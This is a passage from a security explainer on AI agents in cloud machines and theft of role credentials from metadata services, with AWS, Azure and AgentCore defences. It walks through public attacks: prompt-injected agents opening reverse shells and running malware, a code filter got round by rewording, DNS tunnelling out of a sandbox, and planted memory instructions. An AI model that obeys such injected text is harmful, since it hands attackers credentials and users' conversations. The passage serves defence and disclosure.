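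AWS instead advises owners to limit what the credentials can do. Its sample policy allows a role to read and write files in a single named storage bucket. AWS also says the role should have no more permissions than the people who can use the tool. Otherwise, even without a prompt injection from outside, an employee who is not allowed to open a file could ask the agent for the role's credentials and use them to open it.

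### What attackers have achieved in public demonstrations

*Hijacking Cursor's Agent* (Sasson, 2025) describes the best-known takeover of an agent's cloud machine. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, introduced background agents in 2025 that work on remote machines. Researchers at the security company Reco took over one of these machines, which ran on EC2, without using prompt injection.

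A "Show Terminal" button in Cursor's interface gave the researchers a command line on the remote machine. Their account could get administrator rights, because Cursor's agent needs them to install software. They were still inside a container, but it could write to the host machine's disks. They used this to give themselves a login on the host, and then controlled the whole EC2 machine.

Sasson does not report that the team took any credentials from the metadata service. The machine's AWS roles and network settings were "heavily restricted", and the researchers could not move to other systems or see other users' agents. They did find a GitHub token that the agent used to save code, but the token worked only for the user's own repositories. Cursor told them that the behaviour was by design and that it had safeguards against misuse.

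The machine blocked most outgoing traffic but allowed ordinary web connections. Sasson found that data could be taken out by saving it to a GitHub repository or moving it to a folder that the user could download, both normal functions of the product. The GitHub method would have been more useful to an outsider who had hijacked the agent, because downloading from the folder required access to the user's Cursor interface.

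*From Assistant to Adversary* describes attacks using hostile text that researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They created a fake software library on GitHub and posted a report of a made-up bug, including a command that supposedly reproduced it. They then asked Anthropic's demonstration desktop agent to help with the library's open issues. The agent read the bug report from a screenshot and ran the command. This gave the researchers a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it.

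Cursor read the same report, warned the user and refused to continue. So the researchers hid the command in the installation script of a software package and proposed adding the package to the library. When a user asked Cursor to review the proposal, it installed the package to test it, which gave the researchers their reverse shell. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions could easily miss this attack, because installing a project's packages is a normal part of reviewing code.

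NVIDIA describes the targets as developers' own computers and does not report taking cloud credentials. To limit the damage, it recommends running fully autonomous agents on an isolated virtual machine with restricted network access and little access to company data. This protects the developer's laptop, but if the virtual machine is in the cloud, the agent may be able to reach a metadata service that it could not reach from the laptop. The owner therefore also has to consider the role attached to the virtual machine.

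An earlier demonstration comes closest to the full chain on a desktop agent. *ZombAIs*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes an October 2024 attempt to make Claude Computer Use run malware, shortly after Anthropic released it. Claude objected when a web page told it to download a program through the terminal, but complied when a page asked it to download a "Support Tool" and launch it. Claude clicked the link in Firefox, searched for the downloaded file, made it executable, and started it. The program then connected to the author's server and waited for commands.

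Embrace The Red did not say that the machine was in the cloud or report a query to a metadata service. Its *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that the same text later worked against OpenHands, a coding agent. The AI security company HiddenLayer used a PDF to make Claude Computer Use run a destructive command, after disguising the command and claiming that the machine was a test environment.

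No public case appears to exist in which an attacker used hostile text to hijack a full desktop agent and then took credentials from a metadata service. Taking the credentials would be a small technical step after the hijack, since a program under the attacker's remote control can send whatever request the service requires.

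## Does requiring a session token stop a hijacked agent?

Requiring a session token stops an attacker who can make an agent fetch an address but can't control the rest of the request. An attacker who can run code on the agent's machine can still get in, because that code can request a token just as the owner's software does. Amazon introduced the token with IMDSv2 in November 2019, a few months after the Capital One breach became public, to protect servers that relay a stranger's request by mistake. How much it protects an agent depends on the agent's tools.

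### How the exchange works

With IMDSv1, a program sends one request and gets one reply. IMDSv2 needs at least two requests, as AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* explains:

1. A program on the machine sends a PUT request for a session token. The request must include a header stating how many seconds the token should last, from 1 to 21,600 (six hours).
2. The service rejects the request if it carries a header called X-Forwarded-For, which many proxies add when they pass on someone else's request. Otherwise the service returns a token.
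3. The program sends a GET request for the metadata it wants, such as the attached role's credentials, with the token in a header.
4. The service checks the token and replies. If the owner has made tokens mandatory, a request with a missing or expired token gets only an error.

A program can reuse a token until it expires, after six hours at most, or request a new one each time. Expiry therefore doesn't stop an intruder who is still on the machine. The token works only on the machine where the program obtained it, so a stolen token is of little use elsewhere. The temporary credentials that the program gets by presenting the token don't have this restriction.

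The reply in step 2 has another protection. Every packet on an internet network carries a counter. Each device that forwards the packet subtracts one from the counter and discards the packet if the result is zero. The counter often starts at 64, but on the reply carrying the session token it starts at 1 by default. The owner can set this starting value, called the hop limit, anywhere from 1 to 64. A program running directly on the machine receives the reply before anything subtracts from the counter. With the default limit, if the machine tries to forward the reply elsewhere, the counter reaches zero and the token never arrives.

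### The four faults Amazon designed it for

AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, which announced IMDSv2, lists four faults that could expose the metadata service to outsiders. Each of IMDSv2's protections relies on a part of the exchange that the outsider can't control.

Some web application firewalls, if misconfigured, let outsiders send requests to the network behind them. Many are designed to be invisible to the websites they protect, so they pass on every header they receive and add none. Requiring a header would not stop an outsider who could send it through such a firewall, and the request would arrive without an X-Forwarded-For header to show that it had been relayed. Amazon relied on the PUT method to block these requests, because websites and browsers seldom use it and few of these firewalls let it through.

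**Open reverse proxies.** A reverse proxy receives visitors' requests and passes them to the servers behind it. Apache httpd and Squid can both act as one, and misconfiguring them can let visitors reach internal addresses. These proxies also rarely allow PUT. They normally add an X-Forwarded-For header to record who made the original request, and the visitor usually can't prevent that, so the metadata service can detect that the request was relayed.

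In a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, the application writes the request and the attacker influences part of it, often only the address. Amazon analyzed real flaws and found many that also let the attacker add headers, so it wanted a stronger defense than a required header. With IMDSv2, the attacker must also change the request method, read the token in the first reply and include it in a second request.

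If an EC2 machine acts as a router, VPN server or other device that forwards network traffic, a misconfiguration may let an outsider write the whole request to the metadata service, including the method and headers. But the outsider can't change the hop limit on the reply, which keeps the token from leaving the machine.

Some proxies forward every HTTP method and header, so an outsider who finds one can request a session token and use it. The hop limit doesn't help if the proxy runs on the machine, because the proxy receives the reply and passes its contents on in a new connection.

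Amazon examined third-party firewall products and known misconfigurations, and found that "the vast majority do not permit HTTP PUT requests", which are needed to get a session token. It did not publish the number of products or say which ones allowed PUT. The finding is plausible for proxies in front of ordinary websites, but Amazon notes that its S3 storage service uses PUT, and a proxy in front of a service like that has to allow it. Owners can check whether their own proxies allow PUT.

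Amazon's finding applies much less to AI agents, because it concerns how often a mistake gives an outsider control of a whole request. An owner who gives an agent a terminal grants it that control on purpose.

### What different agents can do

The table assumes that the machine has an attached role and that nothing else blocks the metadata service. The middle column covers EC2 machines that accept only IMDSv2, and the right-hand column covers Google Cloud and Azure, which require a header with a fixed value. The entries for tools and browsers are deductions from the vendors' rules, not test results. The entry for hop limit 1 comes from *ECS on EC2* (2025), in which the security firm Latacora tested containers on EC2 machines.

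| What the hijacked agent can use | IMDSv2 required | Fixed header required |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that only fetches addresses | No credentials | No credentials |
| Fetch tool that can add headers but only sends GET | No credentials | Credentials |
| Fetch tool that sets methods and headers | Credentials, if the agent can copy the token into the second request | Credentials |
| Desktop browser, through the address bar and links | No credentials | No credentials |
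| Code directly on the machine | Credentials | Credentials |
| Code in a container, hop limit 1 | Depends on the container's network mode | Credentials by default; no such setting |
| Code in a container, hop limit 2 | Credentials | Credentials by default; no such setting |

Requiring a session token is an effective defence when the agent's tool can only fetch URLs. MarkItDown's server, described earlier, could not have got credentials from a machine that required a token, whatever the hostile text told the agent to do.

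A tool that lets the agent choose the method and headers gives no such protection. In an ordinary SSRF attack, the attacker may have trouble copying a value from one reply into the next request, because the application composes the requests. A language model can copy the value easily, since it reads the first reply as text and writes the second request. The owner can prevent this by fixing the tool's method and headers in the configuration, where the model can't change them.

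An agent that enters the metadata address in a browser sees only an error page, and the same-origin policy would keep a script on a hostile site from reading a token. But an agent that can open the browser's developer tools can send both requests, so it belongs in the table row for tools that can set methods and headers.

Code on the machine can obtain the token and use it to get the credentials. Amazon compares the token to a password, but says the owner doesn't need to deliver it, "because the software gets it for itself". This made IMDSv2 easy to adopt, since administrators didn't have to distribute a new secret. It also means that holding a token proves only that a program could send a PUT request from the machine and read the reply. The service can't distinguish the owner's program from one the agent downloaded from an untrusted website.

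An attacker's program doesn't need its own code to get the token and the credentials, because it can call one of Amazon's libraries, which use IMDSv2 by default. The same reasoning applies to MMDSv2, the version of Amazon's microVM metadata service that requires a token.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), an annual study by the monitoring company, describes Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through software packages. It collects cloud credential files, secrets from cloud services that store passwords and keys, and short-lived credentials from the metadata service. Datadog does not report how many credentials came from the metadata service or how many of the victims' machines required tokens. But if an agent installs an infected package, the malware runs on the machine itself, so requiring a token does not stop it from getting the credentials.

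### Containers and the hop limit

Many owners run an agent's commands in a container to isolate them from the rest of the machine. A hop limit of 1 can then keep those commands from getting a session token. If the machine forwards packets to the container, that counts as an extra hop, so the reply with the token is dropped before it reaches the container.

Whether there is an extra hop depends on the container's network. Latacora tested this on Amazon's Elastic Container Service (ECS), using EC2 machines that required IMDSv2 and had a hop limit of 1. Containers could not reach the metadata in bridge mode, the default, which connects them through a virtual network inside the machine. They could reach it in the two other modes that have a network connection: host mode, in which the container uses the machine's own connection, and awsvpc mode, in which each container task gets its own network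 interface.

An owner who follows the recommendation to use awsvpc mode and relies on the hop limit leaves the host machine's credentials open to the container. Latacora demonstrated this by retrieving the host's role credentials from an awsvpc container.

The host's role can matter even if the container has its own narrow role. Latacora describes an attack called ECScape, in which a malicious container takes the host's credentials from the metadata service and uses them to impersonate the program that manages containers on that machine. Amazon's control system then sends the malicious container the credentials of every other container task running there.

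The hop limit applies only to the reply that carries a session token, and IMDSv1 doesn't use one. If the machine still accepts IMDSv1, a container in any network mode can send a request without a token. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* describes how some of Amazon's libraries retry a token request that gets no answer, then fall back to IMDSv1. An owner therefore has to turn off IMDSv1 before a hop limit of 1 can keep any container out.

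Because of Amazon's defaults, fewer machines than one might expect both require a token and have a hop limit of 1. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines started from the Amazon Linux 2023 image require a token but have a hop limit of 2, so that containers can use the service. The same is true of any other image that an owner marks as IMDSv2-only. An owner who requires tokens this way may raise the hop limit from 1 to 2 without noticing, and a hijacked agent in a bridge-mode container can then complete the token exchange.

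AWS recommends a hop limit of 2 for containers because software in them often needs the machine's role or settings. That is reasonable when the owner wrote the software. If the container exists to confine an agent, the owner should explicitly set the limit to 1. If software in the container needs only a setting, such as the AWS region, the owner can pass it in directly, which AWS suggests as an alternative to the higher limit.

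### The fixed header on Google Cloud and Azure

Amazon says its design is "always strictly more effective than requiring only a static header". This logic holds, because anyone who can complete the IMDSv2 exchange can add a header of their choice, and so could also satisfy Google's or Azure's rule. An attacker who can add a header may still be unable to change the HTTP method, which IMDSv2 also requires.

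The researcher who used a custom GPT to obtain an Azure token in 2025 would have had a harder task against IMDSv2. They would first have needed to send a PUT request for a session token, which they could not have known in advance, and then enter that token in a header.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* noted in 2024 that Google Cloud and Azure enforce their protection by default, while Amazon's customers historically had to require IMDSv2 on each machine. A tool that can only fetch URLs therefore can't get credentials on Google Cloud or Azure, even if the owner has done nothing to prevent it.

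Microsoft now offers a way to distinguish between programs on the same machine, which neither a fixed header nor a session token provides. Microsoft's *Strengthen your Azure security baseline with Metadata Security Protocol*, published on 24 November 2026, announces that the feature is generally available. A program called the Guest Proxy Agent runs on the virtual machine and shares a secret key with the metadata service. It intercepts each metadata request, identifies the process and user that sent it, checks them against a list, and signs the request if the list allows it. With enforcement turned on, the service rejects unsigned requests, including any that bypass the Guest Proxy Agent.

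Basic enforcement would not stop a hijacked agent, because its default list allows every user on the machine to query the metadata service. A script the agent downloads gets its request signed like any other request. The advanced setting lets the owner name the users, groups and processes that may use each part of the service. For example, an owner could allow a monitoring program and refuse the commands the agent runs.

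That works only if the agent's commands run as a separate user without administrator rights. Cursor's agent had those rights so it could install software, and an agent like that could probably run its commands as an approved user. Microsoft also supports the protocol on only some operating systems, including Ubuntu 20.04 and later but not Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.

### How owners can make the token mandatory

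If a machine accepts both versions of Amazon's service, an attacker can use IMDSv1 and ignore the token. AWS tells customers that they won't get the full benefit of IMDSv2 until they disable IMDSv1, but it described IMDSv1 as "fully secure" in its 2019 announcement and again in *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023). That description makes sense only if customers never make the mistakes that IMDSv2 was designed to contain.

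Owners can require the token for a single machine when they launch it. For larger numbers of machines, AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* and AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* describe several broader controls:

| Control | Effect on new machines | Effect on existing machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machine image marked IMDSv2-only | Token required, unless launch or account settings override it | None |
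| Account default | Token required, unless the person launching the machine overrides it | None |
| Account-level enforcement | A launch that would allow IMDSv1 fails | Machines that accept IMDSv1 keep doing so; the others can't turn it back on |
| Declarative policy for the organisation | Sets the default or enforcement across accounts and regions; account administrators can't change it | Same as the setting it applies |
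| Permission policy | Can block launches that don't require the token | Can block changes to metadata settings |

The first two controls only set defaults, so an old launch template that explicitly allows IMDSv1 will override both. Account-level enforcement prevents this, and AWS advises restricting who can switch it off.

Despite its name, the account default that AWS (2024) introduced on 25 March 2024 must be set separately for each region, a geographical area of Amazon's cloud. If an owner sets it in one region and later starts agent machines in another, it does not protect those machines. A declarative policy avoids this problem by covering several regions at once.

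AWS chooses the hop limit in the same order as the token requirement, checking the launch setting first, then the account, then the image. But it evaluates each setting separately. In one of AWS's examples, the image is marked IMDSv2-only, which normally sets the hop limit to 2, but the account sets it to 1. The new machine requires a token and has a hop limit of 1, which is the combination an owner wants for an agent in a bridge-mode container.

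None of the controls turns off IMDSv1 on a machine that is already running. The owner has to change that machine's own setting, which takes effect immediately, without a restart. If Amazon starts machines automatically, the owner also has to update the template, or new machines may still accept IMDSv1.

The main drawback of requiring a token is that old software may stop working. AWS provides a metric that counts IMDSv1 requests on each machine, and an open-source tool that identifies the programs sending them. It advises updating those programs until the count reaches zero before requiring the token. A second metric counts the IMDSv1 requests that the machine rejects afterwards. On an agent machine with fully updated software, a rise in that count is worth investigating because it could come from a hijacked agent's fetching tool.

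Owners who can't update everything at once can instead set a policy that makes Amazon reject calls signed with credentials from IMDSv1. This works because the temporary credentials record which version of the service delivered them. An old machine still hands out IMDSv1 credentials, but a tool that can only fetch URLs can't get credentials that work for those calls. Code running on the machine can get around the policy by requesting credentials through IMDSv2.

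Amazon has been gradually changing its defaults. Since November 2023, machines launched through the web console's Quick Start screen have required the token. AWS planned to make IMDSv2 the default for new types of EC2 machine from mid-2024, while still letting customers enable IMDSv1. Amazon Linux 2027 follows the same approach, and AWS says a later version will probably accept only IMDSv2.

### How many machines require it

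The best public figures, from Datadog, show that companies were slow at first to require IMDSv2. Datadog Security Labs found that as many as 93% of EC2 machines did not require it in September 2022, nearly three years after its release. A year later, 21% of machines required it, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* for 2023, and in 2024 the share was 32%.

The 2024 study also found that the average organisation required the token on 47% of its machines. This is well above the share of all machines that required it, so organisations with large fleets must have required it on a smaller share of theirs. Older machines were only part of the problem, since just 42% of newly launched machines required the token.

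In October 2025, Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* reported that half of EC2 machines required IMDSv2 and that older machines were less likely to require it. This is still the latest figure, because Datadog's November 2026 edition does not update it.

Datadog studied thousands of organisations, all its own customers. Companies that pay for monitoring may configure their machines more carefully than others, in which case the share of all machines that require a token would be lower than Datadog found. Machines that run agents may require a token more often than average because most are new, but Datadog did not count them separately.

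## What did researchers find when they tested Amazon's agent platform?

By October 2026, researchers at four security companies had reported ways to get credentials out of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents. Some attacks started from an employee's permission to run commands and others from a hijacked agent. In the most serious case, one message to a public chatbot exposed the conversations, source code and secrets of other agents in the same account and region. Amazon tightened several default settings, but it considers access to the credentials expected behaviour and holds customers responsible for what the credentials can do.

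### How AgentCore supplies credentials

Amazon made AgentCore generally available in late 2025, according to *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026), the first of two Unit 42 articles on the platform. Each agent or tool runs in its own microVM, created with Amazon's Firecracker software. Amazon also uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, two older services that run code without requiring customers to manage servers.

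As on EC2, software in the microVM reads the attached role's credentials from a metadata service, here the microVM Metadata Service (MMDS). BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* covers four parts of the platform that work this way:

| Part of AgentCore | What runs in the microVM | Attached role |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | An agent or tool that the customer supplies as a container image or ZIP file | Required |
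| Harness | An agent that Amazon manages, using the model, tools and memory the customer chose | Required |
| Code Interpreter | Programs and shell commands | Optional |
| Custom Browser | A Chromium browser controlled by other software | Optional |

An interpreter or browser without a role has no credentials to steal, but an agent in Runtime or Harness always has some, so its owner can only limit what those credentials allow.

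### Credentials in an "isolated" interpreter

Code Interpreter has two network modes, public and sandbox. In public mode, code can reach the internet. Amazon originally described sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external network access".

The company Sonrai Security examined public mode first. Its *AWS AgentCore* points out that people can also use an interpreter without going through an agent. Anyone in the account with permission to start a session and submit code can run programs under the interpreter's role, even if that role has broader permissions than their own.

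Anyone who could extract the role's credentials from a sandboxed interpreter could still use them elsewhere. Sandbox mode let code reach Amazon's S3 storage service but not most other services, so most of the role's permissions appeared useless inside the sandbox. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* explains that this S3 access was a clue that the credentials were present. The interpreter reached its files through ordinary signed calls to S3, so it had to have the credentials somewhere inside the microVM.

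At first, AgentCore refused to run the researchers' code for querying MMDS. They worked out that it was searching the submitted text for the metadata address and part of the path to the metadata. It did not check where the program's network requests went. They rewrote the request so that the text no longer matched, and MMDS returned the credentials.

A filter like this is weak because a programmer can write the same request in many different ways. A network rule would apply to all of them, since it checks where the traffic is going rather than how the program is written.

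The researchers could extract the credentials without an internet connection from the sandbox, because AgentCore returned them in the program's output to the user who had submitted the code. In one test, a user who was not allowed to list the account's EC2 instances used the interpreter's credentials to list them from outside the sandbox.

Sonrai Security concluded that sandboxed interpreters are no safer than public ones if a user in the account sets out to abuse them. Sandbox mode can still hinder an outsider who hijacks an agent, because the outsider does not automatically receive the interpreter's output and must get the agent to pass it on or find another way to extract it.

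Amazon replied that access to MMDS was expected behaviour for the service. Under its "shared responsibility model", customers must configure the roles properly and avoid giving interpreter sessions excessive permissions. Amazon also responded to the report by adding the developer guide page that warns that any code in the microVM can read the credentials.

AgentCore also did not support resource policies at the time, so owners could not simply attach a rule to an interpreter stating who could use it. Sonrai Security instead recommended an organisation-wide rule that let only named agents run code in the interpreter.

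### A way out through name lookups

BeyondTrust found a way to get data out of sandbox mode. Before a program contacts a website, it normally uses a DNS server to look up the numerical address for the site's name. The sandbox blocked general internet connections but still allowed these lookups.

DNS servers pass a lookup on until it reaches a server responsible for the name. If an attacker runs that server, a program can send it data hidden in the names it looks up, and the attacker can send back commands in the replies. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that BeyondTrust used this technique, called DNS tunnelling, to control code in the interpreter and take data out.

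Hadad published the same kind of bypass on 7 April 2026. It removes much of sandbox mode's protection against outsiders. An attacker who hijacks an agent and gets it to run code in the interpreter can have that code collect the credentials and send them out, without needing the agent to repeat them.

Amazon changed its description of sandbox mode to "limited external network access" and said that interpreters can reach S3 and make DNS lookups. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, still listed the flaw as unpatched in March. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10.

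A test reported on the technical site haitmg.pl had a different result. In sandbox mode, lookups for google.com and github.com failed, while lookups for four Amazon services succeeded. The difference might reflect a fix or a different configuration. Two failed lookups are too few to establish that Amazon closed the channel everywhere, so an owner who relies on sandbox mode should test their own interpreters.

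### A metadata service that did not require tokens

Unit 42 also found that MMDS on AgentCore Runtime did not require a session token, a protection that EC2 had offered since 2019. Hadad calls its absence from Amazon's new platform a "critical security regression."

Since 14 February 2026, new agents have started with MMDSv2 only. As a result, in the test on haitmg.pl, MMDS refused a plain request for metadata but answered a request for a token.

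Amazon may not have moved older agents to MMDSv2. Spcnet.it and haitmg.pl both describe the change as applying to new agents or deployments, so owners of agents created before February 2026 can't be sure that the metadata service requires a token.

### Default roles that reached other agents

The second Unit 42 article covers what an attacker could do with the credentials. Amazon's starter toolkit is a command-line program that sets up an agent for a developer. It creates the Runtime, a memory store, storage for the agent's container image, and a role.

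The developer can let the toolkit write the role's permissions. Unit 42 found that the permissions it wrote covered agents and tools across the whole account, not only the new agent. The researchers called this "Agent God Mode" because an attacker who controlled one agent could use its role against all the others.

The role could read any agent's memory, which holds past conversations and other saved information. This required the memory store's identifier, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 used one agent's role to download another agent's container image and found the identifier in a configuration file. With the identifier, an attacker could also plant false entries in the agent's memory.

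The permission to download images covered every container image in the account's registry, including those of programs unrelated to AgentCore. An image can contain source code, internal files and sometimes secrets, so one badly protected agent might expose software that has nothing to do with AI.

The role could also start any other agent and run code in any interpreter. Each interpreter can have its own role, so an attacker who hijacks an agent with few permissions could look for an interpreter with more and run code there. Sonrai found that code running in an interpreter can also take the interpreter's credentials for use outside it.

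In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, the security company Mitigant turns this attack into a repeatable test with two agents in one account, one of them malicious. Mitigant gives the malicious agent the starter toolkit's role, then tries four ways of attacking the other agent. It also reports that users are now advised to replace the starter toolkit with a newer program, the AgentCore CLI.

Unit 42 reported the roles to Amazon on 17 November 2025. Amazon added a warning to its documentation that the roles were "designed for development and testing purposes". Amazon told Unit 42 that they did not follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs, and "should never be used in a production system".

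That answer is frank, but a warning protects only owners who read and act on it. A developer can quickly build a working agent with the toolkit. The agent works as well with excessive permissions as with the right ones, so no failure prompts the developer to write a narrower role before customers start using the agent.

### From a user's permission to an agent's credentials

BeyondTrust looked at attackers who already have an identity in the owner's cloud account, such as an employee or someone who has stolen an employee's login. These attackers may have few permissions, and BeyondTrust wanted to know which permissions would let them take over a more powerful role.

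For Runtime and Harness, the InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand permission alone was enough to get the role's credentials. It lets a user run shell commands as the administrator in an agent's microVM, and BeyondTrust used it to read the credentials with one call.

The command runs alongside the agent and never reaches the language model, so the model cannot refuse it, and filters that check prompts or tool calls cannot catch it. Testing an agent against prompt injection, however thoroughly, therefore does nothing to block this route.

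The method works only on agents that use Amazon's own permission system to check callers. Agents configured to accept JSON Web Tokens, a common form of signed login token, reject the call.

Code Interpreter gave the same result by the method Sonrai had described. Custom Browser was harder because a web page cannot make the browser send the kind of request that MMDSv2 requires. But software that controls the browser can change requests before they are sent. BeyondTrust connected such software from outside the microVM and used it to change the requests to meet MMDSv2's requirements. The browser then displayed the credentials as an ordinary page, which anyone permitted to watch the session could also read.

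An attacker who uses an existing agent gets the role its owner attached to it. If the attacker can also create AgentCore resources and assign roles to them, they can choose a more powerful role, as long as that role's settings allow AgentCore to use it. They then start a new agent, interpreter or browser with that role and take the credentials from it.

Owners may grant the dangerous permission without realising it. Amazon's ready-made policy BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess includes it, as does any policy that allows all AgentCore actions. Amazon recommends withholding it from anyone who does not need to run commands directly. BeyondTrust suggests denying it across the organisation, except to those on an approved list, and checking who can assign roles that AgentCore may use. It also advises owners to create interpreters and browsers without a role when the code running in them does not need to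 call Amazon's services.

In September 2026, BeyondTrust's research team, Phantom Labs, reported flaws in the AgentCore software development kit (SDK), the code library developers use to build on the platform. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two flaws that could let attackers run commands in the sandbox and reach AWS credentials. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that the name of a software package could be enough to give attackers an opening.

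This requires less access than permission to run commands, because package names are ordinary data that an agent may handle while setting up a project, and an outsider may be able to influence them. Spcnet.it mentions code injection and SSRF flaws in AgentCore's developer software that received their own CVE numbers, the identifiers used in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Amazon can fix bugs like these by updating the software, but code in the microVM would still be able to read the role's credentials.

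### AgentCorruption: from one message to every agent in the region

On 8 October 2026 the security research group Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, an attack that combined access to the metadata service with the overly broad default role. The group presented the work at SecTor, a security conference in Toronto. The attacker only needed to chat with one public agent, such as a customer-support chatbot.

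*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Zenity built a simple agent with Strands, Amazon's open-source kit for building agents, and gave it the kit's standard tool for sending web requests. In the chat, the researchers asked the agent to fetch its metadata and send the result to their server. It did, and they received the temporary credentials of its role. The same approach worked when the agent had a tool for running shell commands.

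Zenity concluded that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level". The two tests support this, since both tools led to the same credentials. But the choice of tool still matters once MMDS requires a token.

The credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer, outside AgentCore. What they could do next depended on the role. Zenity used the default one, which covered all AgentCore resources in the region. The last column shows what Zenity found when it checked the default role again on 29 September 2026:

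| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did with it | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| List log groups | Found all the agents and memory stores in the region | None specified |
| Read all container images | Downloaded other agents' images, including source code | None specified |
| Invoke agents | Called internal agents that were never meant to be public | Could no longer call other agents |
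| List users, sessions and events | Read private conversations | Could no longer read them |
| Create and delete events | Altered conversation histories and long-term memory | None specified |
| Retrieve secrets and stored keys | Obtained API keys and login secrets for connected services | Lost access to AWS Secrets Manager |

Zenity also found that Amazon had narrowed some other permissions, which may include those marked "none specified".

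Stolen API keys for connected services could extend the damage beyond Amazon. For example, if an agent uses an API key to update a company's customer database at another provider, a thief with that key may have the same access. Cancelling the stolen Amazon credentials would not cancel the API key.

The researchers added entries to other agents' long-term memory with instructions to visit an attacker's web address before every reply and do what it said there. Temporary credentials expire within hours, but these entries remain until someone removes them. The attacker can also change the instructions at that address without returning to the victim's account.

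Spcnet.it reports that the planted instructions also made an agent forward future conversations to the attacker. Users would have little reason to suspect this, since they would still be talking to their company's usual agent. After an attack like this, the owner has to replace the credentials and also inspect the agents' memories.

AgentCorruption comes closer to a complete attack than the earlier studies because it begins with someone who has no permissions in the account. But it was demonstrated on an agent that Zenity had built, so it does not show how often a well-defended public agent would obey such a message. Spcnet.it knew of no real attacks using the method. The researchers typed the request themselves instead of hiding it in a web page, but anyone can type a request to a public agent.

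The damage also had limits. Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, reports that the attack could spread to other agents in the same AWS account and region. Keeping sensitive agents in a separate account from a public chatbot would have protected them much better than running both in the same account.

### Nine months from report to narrower role

Cornelißen's timeline, based on Zenity's report, shows that Amazon dealt with the metadata service much sooner than with the role:

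| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports the access to the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the default role's excessive permissions |
| 14 February 2026 | AgentCore begins starting all new agents with MMDSv2 only |
| 25 February 2026 | Amazon tells Zenity that it is working on the underlying cause; the role is unchanged |
| 12 April 2026 | Amazon closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
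| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds that Amazon has greatly restricted the role |

Amazon narrowed the role at some point between the last two dates, more than five months after Zenity reported it. Unit 42 had already reported the toolkit's roles to Amazon in November 2025, and they had much the same permissions to download every image, read other agents' memories and start other agents. Both groups were probably describing the same default. If so, it remained in place for at least seven months after the first report.

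### Would the token have stopped Zenity's message?

The token requirement would not have protected an agent with a shell tool, as BeyondTrust's tests on AgentCore confirm.

The answer is less certain for Strands' web tool, http_request. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), a security bulletin about a flaw in the tool, describes it as a way to make requests to APIs. APIs often require custom headers and methods such as PUT, as does the token exchange, so a general-purpose API tool would normally let the model set both.

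The flaw shows that the model could control more than the address. An operator could tell the tool to send a particular credential only to approved sites, but the model could still choose a proxy, a server that relays the request. That credential was one the operator had given the tool, not the role's.

The web tool could therefore probably have met the token requirement, though this is an inference from what it was built to do. Cornelißen says only that the February change made the first step harder, and Spcnet.it says it made attacks through simple SSRF or prompt injection much harder. Both descriptions fit Zenity's agent less well than an agent that can only fetch addresses.

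### Who is responsible for the defaults?

Amazon does not regard AgentCorruption as a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". Amazon had given Sonrai much the same answer. In Amazon's view, the platform is supposed to deliver the role's credentials to the microVM, and the customer decides what the role may do.

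There is a good case for this position. An agent that calls Amazon's services needs a way to prove its identity, and EC2 machines have received their credentials in a similar way since 2012. Only the customer knows which files and services an agent needs. If Zenity's agent had had a role limited to its own resources, the stolen credentials would not have given access to all the other agents. Cornelißen also identifies the broad default role as the step that let an attacker go from one compromised agent to many.

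But the researchers have a stronger case about the defaults. In the Capital One breach, Amazon could argue that the customer had given the firewall's role too much access, whereas on AgentCore, Amazon's own toolkit wrote the excessive permissions. A customer who accepted them made a mistake, but Amazon had made that mistake easy and could have prevented it for everyone by changing the toolkit.

Amazon wrote some of the documentation after researchers reported the problems, so calling the behaviour "documented" is also a weaker defence than it seems. It published the page on credentials after hearing from Sonrai and added the warning about default roles after hearing from Unit 42. It replaced its promise of complete isolation in sandbox mode after BeyondTrust showed that DNS lookups could leave the sandbox. Even a customer who read the earlier documentation carefully could have been misled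 about the sandbox.

Amazon later made MMDSv2 the default for new agents and eventually removed several of the role's most dangerous permissions, which suggests that safer defaults were practical.

Nobody has published how many companies ran production agents with the default role. Mitigant, which has a commercial interest in the answer, says the exposure is real for organisations that missed the warning, but gives no count. Customers' slow move to IMDSv2 on EC2 suggests that many would have kept the default.

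The narrower default may not have fixed the agents that owners already run. The toolkit creates the role in the customer's own account, and a change to the toolkit does not necessarily alter existing roles. Owners who used it before late September 2026 need to check the permissions of each existing role, starting with the agents that the public can talk to.

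## What can a thief do with the credentials, and who would notice?

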